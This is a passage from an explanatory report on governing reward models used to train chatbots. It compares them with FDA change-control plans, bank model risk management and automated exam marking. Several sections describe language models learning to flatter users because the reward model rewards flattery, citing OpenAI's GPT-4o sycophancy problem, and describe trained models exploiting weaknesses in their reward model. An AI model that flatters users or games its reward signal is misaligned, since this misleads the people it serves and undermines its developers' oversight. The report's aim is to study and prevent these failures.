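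Aldridge and Krawciw argue that companies often underestimate the cost of wrongful declines because fraud losses appear on a financial statement and lost goodwill does not. The fraud model will then look accurate by the company's own measures while being optimized for the wrong goal. It may also decline payments from some ethnic groups or neighbourhoods more often, because its objective gives so little weight to avoiding this.

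The paper therefore treats the ratio of the two costs as the fraud model's reward function. Before launch and at every retraining, someone outside the team responsible for accuracy would approve the ratio, and the company would check whether wrongful declines fall more heavily on protected groups. The ratio and the model would have separate version histories, so that no one could mistake a policy change for a routine update. The paper supports its wider framework with simulations and case studies, but none of them tests whether approving the ratio reduces harm. Still, the procedure takes little effort to try and is easy to apply to the points in a rubric or the weights of several reward signals.

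### One change, from trigger to rollback

An audit finding, such as a reward model adding 0.2 to the score of flattering answers, can trigger a change. So can falling agreement with fresh labels, a cluster of complaints, or a trained model whose answers have moved away from those the reward model learned from. It is best to agree on triggers in advance, because a team close to a launch has an incentive to treat a warning as minor.

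The developer can patch the reward model or retrain it. A patch, such as a penalty for flattery, is quick but needs a reliable flattery detector. Retraining on new comparisons takes longer and may change the scores of answers unrelated to flattery. With either method, changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of any new problem.

The next step is a parallel run, in which the old version's scores stay in use while the new version scores the same cases without affecting anything. This requires few human labels, because people only need to judge the pairs that the two versions rank differently. When both versions rank a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so a label cannot show which version is better.

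For example, suppose the versions differ on 6 per cent of pairs and people side with the new one in 60 per cent of those. The new version is then more accurate by 0.06 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 1.2 percentage points. At the usual significance level and power, detecting this takes about 200 labelled disagreements, which the developer can find by running both versions on about 3,300 pairs. Measuring each version's accuracy on its own random sample would take about 17,000 labelled comparisons per version.

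A reward model used in training needs more than a parallel run. The answers scored in that run come from a language model trained with the old version, so they do not show which weaknesses in the new version a model would learn to exploit. To find out, the developer can briefly train two copies of the same saved language model, one with each version of the reward model, and compare the results.

Someone who did not build the new version should then approve or reject it, using criteria set before the results came in. If they approve it, the developer releases it in stages. A bank might use a new credit score for 5 per cent of applicants at first. An AI company might train on the new reward signal and offer the resulting model to a small share of users. Reviewers can miss rare faults if they check too few cases at each stage. They have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent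 chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000.

To allow a rollback, the owner has to keep the old scorer working, along with its prompts, thresholds and scaling. For a reward model, it also has to keep a copy of the language model from before the change. It should decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback and who can order one at short notice, even on a weekend, since the GPT-4o problem became clear on a Sunday.

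### Scores from two versions are not comparable

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a new version may use a different scale. The table shows the scores that three versions of a reward model might give the same two answers.

| | Old version | New version A | New version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 3.1 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Worse answer | 2.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
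| Gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted preference for the better answer | 73% | 73% | 88% |

Version A scores both answers 3.5 lower than the old version does but makes the same prediction. A filter that discards answers scoring below 2 would keep both answers under the old version and discard both under version A. A chart of average reward would also show a sharp drop on the day of the switch, even if the answers were no worse than before.

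Version B is more dangerous because it changes the strength of training. If all its gaps are twice as large, a flattery bonus of 0.2 becomes 0.4. In the idealised calculation with a KL weight of 0.05, training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 3,000 instead of 55. If 2 per cent of answers were flattering before training, 98 per cent are afterwards, instead of 53 per cent. If version B is one of several reward signals, doubling its gaps has the same effect as doubling its weight.

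The usual remedy is to have both versions score a fixed set of answers and rescale the new scores until the typical gap matches the old one. This loses information if the larger gaps are justified. Fresh labels can show whether they are. If people choose the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time, version B is better calibrated. Even then, the developer has to set the KL weight, the signal weights and any thresholds again.

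### A new scorer does not repair old models

Correcting a reward model does not change the language models already trained on it, and training them further with the corrected version may not help either. Suppose the developer of the model whose flattery rose from 2 to 53 per cent removes the bonus for flattery and continues training, with the KL penalty now measured from the flattering model. Flattering and plain answers then earn equal rewards, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and flattery stays at 53 per cent.

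To get back to 2 per cent, the developer must either retrain the original language model or replace the bonus with a penalty of 0.2, which cancels the factor of 55. A neutral scorer is right for the next model but too weak to correct this one.

The record of trained models shows where such repairs are needed. It has to include models that learned from another model's answers. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI removed the reward for goblins. With a complete record, the company would have known to check that model as soon as it suspected the Nerdy signal.

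### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to medical AI in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

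The FDA explained how to write a predetermined change control plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version (2025) has the same title and calls for the same three elements. As Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), this version covers all three main routes by which the FDA reviews devices. The guidance is based on a binding law but is not itself binding.

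The 2024 text gives the plan three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists a small number of specific changes and the reason for each. The manufacturer states how often it expects to make them, whether software or staff will do so, and whether every device will receive the same update. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy and accepting images from a new model of scanner.
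- **The modification protocol** sets out, for each change, how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the AI model, test the result and deliver the update.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The testing rules are the most useful part for other fields. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If updates were compared only with the latest version and allowed to be slightly worse, five updates that each lose 2 percentage points of accuracy could all pass, leaving the device 10 points worse than the one the FDA authorised.

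If a change fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause lay outside the plan. The protocol also covers how users will learn about updates and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. Rollback appears only in an appendix, as one of many questions for manufacturers to consider, and deserves more attention.

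The FDA uses a hypothetical patient monitor to illustrate the limits of a plan. The monitor sounds an alarm when someone in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the monitor still detects nearly as many real emergencies. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go into use. In another scenario, the retrained monitor also predicts emergencies before they begin, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

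The manufacturer will probably also need a new application if it makes a planned change without following the protocol, and generally if it wants to alter the plan itself. A plan can never change the device's intended use. EU law has a comparable threshold, "substantial modification". Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

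### How manufacturers have used the plans

In 2024, 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised (16.7 per cent) had a change plan, according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The final guidance came out only that December, so later figures may well be higher. The count covers plans, not changes made under them. Plans can save a lot of time, since devices on the most common review route waited a median of 151 days. But they take more preparation than an ordinary application, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025).

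The update to Fibresolve, made by the US company Imvaria, is a well-documented example of a change made under a plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second AI model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

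| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required statistical evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, and version 2 passed easily. The published figures imply that the versions disagreed on only 10 patients and that version 2 was right about 8 of them. Ten disagreements are too few to show that version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say only that it preserved version 1's performance with modest improvements.

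The margin was generous enough that, with the same statistical uncertainty, version 2 would still have passed if it had identified 5 percentage points fewer of the patients with the disease. Imvaria had also validated version 1 on the same test patients, and a test set becomes less independent each time a developer sees results on it. However, the company kept version 1 in service as a fallback for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, who made up 29 of the 300, and this would make a full rollback easier.

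### Could a reward model have such a plan?

For routine changes, it could. The table sketches what an AI company might commit to in advance.

| Planned change | Test before use | Needs a fresh review if |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new comparisons | Agreement with hidden labels no worse than for the original and latest versions | The annotators' instructions change |
| Reduce a known bias | Paired tests show a smaller bonus for that feature and no larger ones for others | The correction affects which facts the scorer rewards |
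| Adjust a signal's weight | A short training run, followed by tests of the trained model's habits | The weight leaves an agreed range |
| Reword a rubric | Old and new wording agree on a fixed set of answers, apart from the intended differences | The new wording adds or removes a criterion |

Adding a reward signal or letting a grader read a new kind of text would always require a new review, so OpenAI could not have treated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal as routine. The FDA's impact assessment would also have been relevant because it covers the combined effect of all the changes, and OpenAI's changes seemed beneficial until the company combined them. The review would still have failed if nobody had included a test for sycophancy.

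Reward models are harder to plan for than medical devices. Fibresolve has one narrow purpose, and 95 per cent of its test patients had surgical tissue available to support the diagnosis. A chatbot's reward model rates answers on almost any subject, and for most subjects the only reference for checking a rating is another judgement. The effects of changing a reward model also appear only after a chatbot has been trained with it, so the tests have to include a training run, which costs far more than scoring 300 scans.

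Reward models may also change more often than a yearly or quarterly plan allows. Liu and colleagues expect future systems to update the reward model and the trained model together. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests limiting how far they may change. But according to Morgan Lewis, all of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA had authorised as of mid-2025 used locked algorithms, which do not adapt during use. The FDA's record therefore offers little evidence about how well such limits work.

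The biggest difference is enforcement. A device manufacturer can lose the right to sell a device if it departs from its plan, whereas an AI company could rewrite the plan for its own reward model the day before a launch. The company could make its plan more credible by publishing it, having someone outside the training team approve amendments, and reporting every departure from it. The device rules cited in the 2024 guidance also require manufacturers to keep records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years. By the same standard, an AI company would need to keep its records until it retires the last language model trained on the reward model's scores.

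## How do banks and lenders govern their scores?

US banks were keeping inventories of their models and testing them independently long before ChatGPT, which they call *model risk management*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published advice on credit-scoring models as early as 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued fuller guidance, usually called SR 11-7. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a looser version, SR 26-2. Separate laws let borrowers find out why a lender turned them down and correct the data behind the score.

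### A credit model's path through a bank

Bank regulators define a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, which includes credit scores and forecasts of trading losses. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the text attached to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC say a model can do harm if it is wrong, or if it is sound but misused, for example if a lender applies a credit-card score to small-business loans.

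Suppose a bank builds a new score to decide who gets a credit card. It first adds the score to its inventory of models that are in use, in development or recently retired. The entry lists the score's purpose, any limits on its use, the sources of its inputs, the people who built and checked it, and the dates of past and planned checks. One office keeps the inventory for the whole bank, which makes it easier to see where several models rely on the same data or assumptions.

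The bank then decides how much scrutiny the score needs. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) bases this on *materiality*, which combines the size of the business that depends on the model with the importance of its purpose. A score that controls $4 billion of lending needs a full validation, while one used to choose who receives a brochure may need only an inventory entry and an occasional check that nobody has started using it for a more important purpose.

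People who did not build the score and have no stake in its approval then validate it. They examine the developers' reasons for choosing each input, check whether the data resembles the bank's own customers, and change inputs slightly to see whether the score changes sharply. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should tightly restrict the score's use or not use it until the deficiencies are fixed.

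Once the score is in use, the bank checks that its data is still accurate and that only authorised staff have changed the code. It checks that applicants still resemble those in the original data, often using the population stability index. It also studies *overrides*, in which a loan officer goes against the score. If overrides consistently lead to better results, the score probably needs rebuilding.

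*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. If a score gives each of 10,000 new cardholders a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect about 500 defaults. If people defaulted independently, the number would fall between 457 and 543 about 95 per cent of the time. A count of 600 would need an explanation, though not necessarily a new score, because a recession makes many people default at once. Final results take a year, so the agencies also recommended early-warning measures. A bank could, for example, track the share of cardholders who miss a payment in the first three months.

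Even a bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it lends to. Suppose it rejects 3,000 applicants because its score puts their chance of default at 25 per cent, when only 10 per cent of them would have defaulted. The bank can't detect this error from its own repayment records. It would have to lend to a random sample of these applicants or buy data on how they repaid other lenders.

Internal auditors check the process without repeating the validation. They look at whether the model inventory is complete, whether validators did their work on time and whether staff respected the limits on each model. They report to the bank's board.

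None of this helps unless somebody can stop a bad model. The agencies call this *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. Training slides from the St. Louis Fed warn that independence on the organisational chart "does not suffice". The 2011 guidance suggests looking for cases in which validation changed a model or its use. If a bank's validators have never blocked or restricted anything, they are weak unless the bank's models are excellent.

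### Validating a model the bank cannot see

Banks also buy scores from vendors, who may keep the formula secret. A bank still has to validate its own use of the score. Under the 2011 guidance, it should obtain evidence of how the vendor built and tested the score, what data the vendor used and where the score works poorly. SR 26-2 keeps this principle but acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or method.

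A bank can learn a lot about a vendor's credit score without seeing the formula. It can submit invented credit files that differ in one detail, just as auditors test a reward model with pairs of answers, or compare the vendor's scores with another model's. It can also check the scores against how often its own borrowers default. Suppose the vendor reports that 2 per cent of people who score between 700 and 719 default, but 3.5 per cent of the bank's customers in that band do. If default rates among its customers still fall as scores rise, the score ranks them correctly and the bank may only need a higher cut-off.

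The bank should also plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. A developer that uses another company's language model as a grader could run the same checks on its own data.

### The London Whale

One of the best-documented model failures at a regulated bank happened less than a year after SR 11-7 came out. In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, including one nicknamed the London Whale, held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The losses reached at least $6.2 billion.

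One of the bank's limits on the office used *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 in 20. As with other scorers, a high number is supposed to make someone act. The office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. The bank switched to a new VaR model that halved the measured risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor site's summary of the Senate investigation.

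JPMorgan's own task force later found several mistakes in the new model. The most significant was in a spreadsheet that calculated relative changes in default-related rates. The modeller had intended

(new − old) / ((new + old) / 2),

but the spreadsheet calculated

(new − old) / (new + old).

This error halved every change. A rise from 100 to 110 should have counted as 9.5 per cent but counted as 4.8, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because there were other mistakes and the bank had also changed its method.

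The bank's Model Review Group had seen part of the problem. ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the group as calling the manual spreadsheet process "error prone". The bank approved the model anyway and never automated the calculations. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. Insider Monkey reports that another risk model had put possible losses at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual total, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The 2011 guidance had called for an investigation when a model and a benchmark disagree, and had warned that a model's users are less likely to question results that favour them.

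Outside supervision failed too. The OCC had received reports of the breaches, but its officials told the Senate they had focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the Senate report criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades.

JPMorgan had the committees and reviews that the guidance described, but lacked effective challenge. One case cannot show how often this happens. It also provides little evidence of how many losses the system has prevented, because banks rarely publicise the models their validators reject.

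### What changed in 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Who validates | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
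| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple spreadsheet arithmetic does not count as a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The agencies also state in SR 26-2 that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, cites supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling as the reasons for it. The aim was to match the effort to each bank's risks. This is reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models, which gains little from a full yearly review of each.

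The London Whale case makes the new guidance's treatment of spreadsheets harder to defend. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it relied on statistical theory. But its worst known mistake was a division error in a spreadsheet, and a bank could now treat a similar calculation as outside the guidance. The new text also drops the advice to study overrides, which take little effort to record.

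Examiners can still act if poor model management breaks the law or is an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The OCC issued a final rule on such practices in August 2026. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### The gap for generative AI

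SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions for its user. The agencies excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning credit score but not a language model that grades loan applications. A reward model used by a bank would be a borderline case because it is built from a language model but outputs only a number.

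The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models. It objects that regulators removed the framework without replacing it, although examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI. The article also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act despite being labeled guidance. That finding does not show that the guidance was binding, because the Act also covers some non-binding documents.

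Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. This leaves each bank to choose those practices.

The agencies promised in April to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request. The agencies could build on a similar request that five federal regulators made in March 2021, which Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes.

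Examiners have moved faster and were asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published their own examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

In November the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for generative and agentic AI. The title is the federal government's new term for AI and does not imply that banks have systems smarter than people. The framework covers familiar subjects such as testing, vendors, internal audit and independent challenge. It suggests classifying AI by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple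 program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks, and they don't have to use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does give banks an idea of what examiners may consider. Banks still can't tell from it what examiners would find good enough.

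### The rights of the person scored

Model risk management mainly protects the bank, while two laws from the 1970s protect the applicant. Under one of them, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. Anyone it turns down is entitled to the specific main reasons, not just a statement that their score was too low.

The official commentary on the act's main regulation describes one way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Here is an invented example:

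| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 95 | 35 |
| Debt compared with credit limits | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 28 | None |

The lender would give payment history and debt as the main reasons. Identifying the reasons is easy when a score is a sum of points, but in a machine-learning model the factors interact, so two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same decision.

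When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score it used, the main factors that lowered the score and the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

These rights help find errors that the lender would miss, because borrowers know whether they paid a bill and have a strong reason to check. In a Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, published in 2013, about one in five had an error corrected after disputing it. For about one in twenty, the correction raised their score enough that they might get a cheaper loan. The study is good evidence for the right to correct data, but it did not test whether the scoring formulas were fair.

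Individual borrowers cannot see whether a score disadvantages a whole group, so lenders run fair-lending tests. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The lender might find that replacing one input raises the approval rate for Black applicants to 50 per cent, and the ratio to 0.83, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lenders generally may not ask about race for most loans other than mortgages, so analysts have to estimate it from names and addresses.

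The legal reason to run such tests is *disparate impact*, the principle that a policy can be discriminatory without intent. A policy that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if it lacks a sufficient business reason, or if a less harmful alternative would work as well. The federal government has been retreating from this principle. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give it low priority, and in July the OCC stopped examining banks for it. In November the CFPB proposed removing it from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In August 2026 the OCC announced the rescission of an interagency statement on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders can design for disadvantaged groups.

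Lenders still have reasons to test. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging that its AI underwriting had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The EU has separate rules on credit scoring.

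### What carries over to reward models

An AI company could adopt much of the banks' system with little change. It could list its reward signals, rank them by the harm their faults might do, and have people outside the training team validate them. Both versions of the bank guidance also recommend examining how models interact and what data or assumptions they share. This would be especially useful for reward models, because OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal did harm in combination with other changes, and many public reward models share a base model.

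AI companies could also adopt lenders' analysis of overrides. In April 2025 OpenAI trusted its favourable metrics over its testers' unease. A company could log every launch where testers' judgments conflicted with the metrics, and check later which had been right. After a few dozen launches, it would know how much weight to give the testers.

A training team welcomes a rising reward, as JPMorgan's traders welcomed a falling VaR, so the person who can block a reward model should not depend on the launch for a bonus or promotion. A yearly review would be too slow for a model updated as often as GPT-4o was. Validation after every material change, which the 2011 guidance also recommended, would suit it better.

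Outcomes analysis is much harder to copy because most chatbot answers have no equivalent of a repaid or defaulted loan. But the banks' problem with rejected applicants has a close parallel. Training steers a language model away from low-scoring answers, so users rarely see them and cannot report when one would have been better. A developer can have people judge a random sample of low-scoring answers, which is much cheaper than making risky loans.

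The banks' measure of importance would also need to change for reward models. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and JPMorgan had good reason to fix its VaR model because the bank lost its own money. A chatbot that flatters people may harm them while earning more for its developer, so ranking risks by the developer's losses could put flattery near the bottom.

Borrowers' rights do not transfer easily either. Nobody tells chatbot users that a reward model helped shape the answers they get, and telling them would achieve little, because they have no score or file of their own to correct. Group tests are more promising because they do not depend on individual notices. A developer could ask the trained model the same questions in several dialects, or under different names, and have people compare the quality of the answers.

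## How is automated exam marking kept in line with human markers?

Exam marking is a closer precedent for reward models than credit scoring is, because no later outcome, such as a repaid loan, shows whether an essay's mark was right. Testing companies train an automated scorer, which they call an *engine*, to imitate human marks, and they can check it only against more human marks. US states use engines on tests that millions of students take.

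### How an engine learns to mark

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to mark most written answers in its school tests, known as STAAR. A redesign had added essays in every grade, and officials estimated that using only human markers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The state hired almost 10,000 fewer markers in 2024 than in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*.

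The engine comes from a contractor, Cambium. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, it measures features of writing quality, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. Cambium trains it separately for each question on answers that people have already marked, and holds back 15 per cent of these for testing. Two people normally mark each essay, and the student receives the sum of their marks. The engine copies this arrangement with two models, one trained to predict the first marker's mark and the other the second's.

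The engine can only be as consistent as the human marks it is trained on. ACT's *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023), a report on another engine, warns that an unclear rubric leads to inconsistent human marks, which make it hard to train a reliable model.

### Measuring agreement

The share of essays on which the engine and a person give the same mark is a crude measure. Some matches happen by chance, and a miss by one mark counts the same as a miss by three. *Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for both:

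κ = 1 − (Σ d² × observed essays) / (Σ d² × essays expected by chance),

where d is the difference between the two marks and each sum runs over every combination of marks. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a person and an engine each mark the same 100 essays out of 2:

| Human mark | Engine gives 0 | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
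| 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The engine and the human marker differ by one mark on 20 essays and never by two, so the top sum is 20. If the engine had assigned the same marks at random, each of the four cells one mark off would hold 25 × 50 / 100 = 12.5 essays, and each of the two cells two marks off would hold 6.25. The bottom sum is therefore 4 × 12.5 × 1 + 2 × 6.25 × 4 = 100, and kappa is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80.

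The usual standards for approving an engine come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a study from the testing company ETS, list three thresholds that testing programmes have taken from it:

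- Kappa, or the correlation, between engine and human marks should be at least 0.70. At that level the engine accounts for roughly half the variance in marks (0.7² = 0.49).
- Kappa should be less than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers. If two people reach 0.85, the engine has to exceed 0.75.
- The engine's average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

Williamson and colleagues also call for evidence of how automated scoring affects subgroups. Texas applies its limits separately to girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, poorer students, and students learning English. In spring 2024, the scoring met the limits for every group on every essay question. On one of the eight two-mark short-answer questions, it failed to meet them for boys and for students learning English.

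Cambium ran this evaluation of its own engine, and some of the tests were weaker than they look. On one grade 10 question, using answers held back from training, the engine matched the final human mark 77 per cent of the time, while two human markers matched each other 84 per cent of the time. The 7-point gap exceeded the limit of 5.25 points. The question passed on a much larger sample, where the gap was 4.6 points, but the engine had trained on about a quarter of those answers.

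Comparing an engine with human markers also sets a low bar when the markers disagree with each other. Casabianca and colleagues prefer to compare the engine's marks with the average that many markers would give the same answer. On one question they found that kappa was 0.86 and the average marks almost matched, but the engine's squared error was only 25 per cent lower than if every answer had been given the average mark. Estimating this reduction requires answers marked by two people, and only 568 of the 11,532 answers in their main dataset were.

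### High agreement can hide a shift

In the table above, the engine gave ten essays a mark too many and ten a mark too few, so its average equals the human average. Suppose 20 of the 100 students attended the same coaching school and wrote all ten overmarked essays. Their average is half a mark too high, or 0.7 standard deviations, and everyone else's is an eighth of a mark too low. The engine still passes because the table does not change: kappa is still 0.80 and the overall difference in averages is still zero.

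On one essay in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, ETS's marking engine, e-rater, gave test takers from mainland China over half a point more than human markers did, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. It gave African Americans lower marks than human markers did. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, takes these figures from ETS's research.

ETS researchers suggested that some Chinese students had memorised long passages at coaching schools. A human marker may recognise such text as off topic, but e-rater gives it high scores for grammar and structure. Perelman adds that e-rater misses many errors with "a" and "the" but is good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are more common in some African American writing. Under either explanation, e-rater's proxies for good writing favour one group's writing habits over another's.

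Adding marks together can also hide a shift. For grade 7 spelling and grammar in Texas, one of the two models had a kappa of 0.74, higher than the 0.69 between two people, but its average mark was 0.23 standard deviations too high, well over the limit. The other model marked slightly low, so the combined mark was only 0.07 too high and the question passed.

### Second readings during the exam

In December 2023, roughly 8 in 10 written answers on one Texas English exam got zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people marked all the answers. *STAAR Test Scores Are Low, as We All Knew They Would Be*, by the teachers' union Texas AFT, raises the question of whether the new automated marking engine was to blame. State officials said that many students who sit the autumn exam have already failed it once. Comparing the two sets of scores can't show whether the engine caused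 the increase in zeros, because both the students and the marking method differed.

A person has to mark some of the same answers without seeing the engine's marks. In spring 2024 the Texas engine marked all 9.69 million answers, and people then marked 28.2 per cent of them, for one of three reasons:

| Why a person marked the answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% |
| Unusual wording or an unusual mark | 2.3% |
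| Engine had low confidence in its mark | 16.4% |

Two people read every essay selected. If their marks differ by more than one on either of the two criteria, an expert decides. The human mark always replaces the engine's. Cambium and the agency reviewed reports on agreement every day during the exam. In the random check, the engine's average essay marks stayed within 0.10 standard deviations of the human averages on every question, but this result does not cover the previous December.

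The low-confidence rule finds answers that are hard to mark. On short answers, the engine matched the final human mark 87 per cent of the time in the random sample but 73 per cent among low-confidence answers. Two people also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers, at 79 per cent instead of 85. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some of e-rater's warning flags were more consistent than others at picking out essays that e-rater and people would mark differently.

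One large gap in Texas's checks is that essays given an automatic zero did not go to human markers, even for the random check. About 10 per cent of all essays, and almost 16 per cent of those in grade 3, got an automatic zero, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or because at least 80 per cent of the text matched the question or reading passage.

### Drift in the engine and in the markers

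Students' writing changes from year to year, so Texas retrains its engine on human marks from the current exam and then uses it to mark every answer again. In 2024, however, only 17 per cent of the randomly selected essays had human marks in time for the retraining, and for the grade 10 essay the figure was 6 per cent.

Retraining also passes changes in the markers' standards on to the engine. If this year's markers are more generous than last year's, the new engine will be too, and agreement between them will stay as high as before. Testing companies can detect this by mixing old scripts in with the new ones. If markers now give last year's scripts 0.2 marks more on average than they got at the time, the markers have become more lenient.

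Rescoring old exam scripts can also reveal a change in the engine's software, just as rescoring a fixed set of answers does for a reward model. It cannot show how the engine handles new kinds of writing, so human markers still need to read new scripts.

### The Massachusetts error

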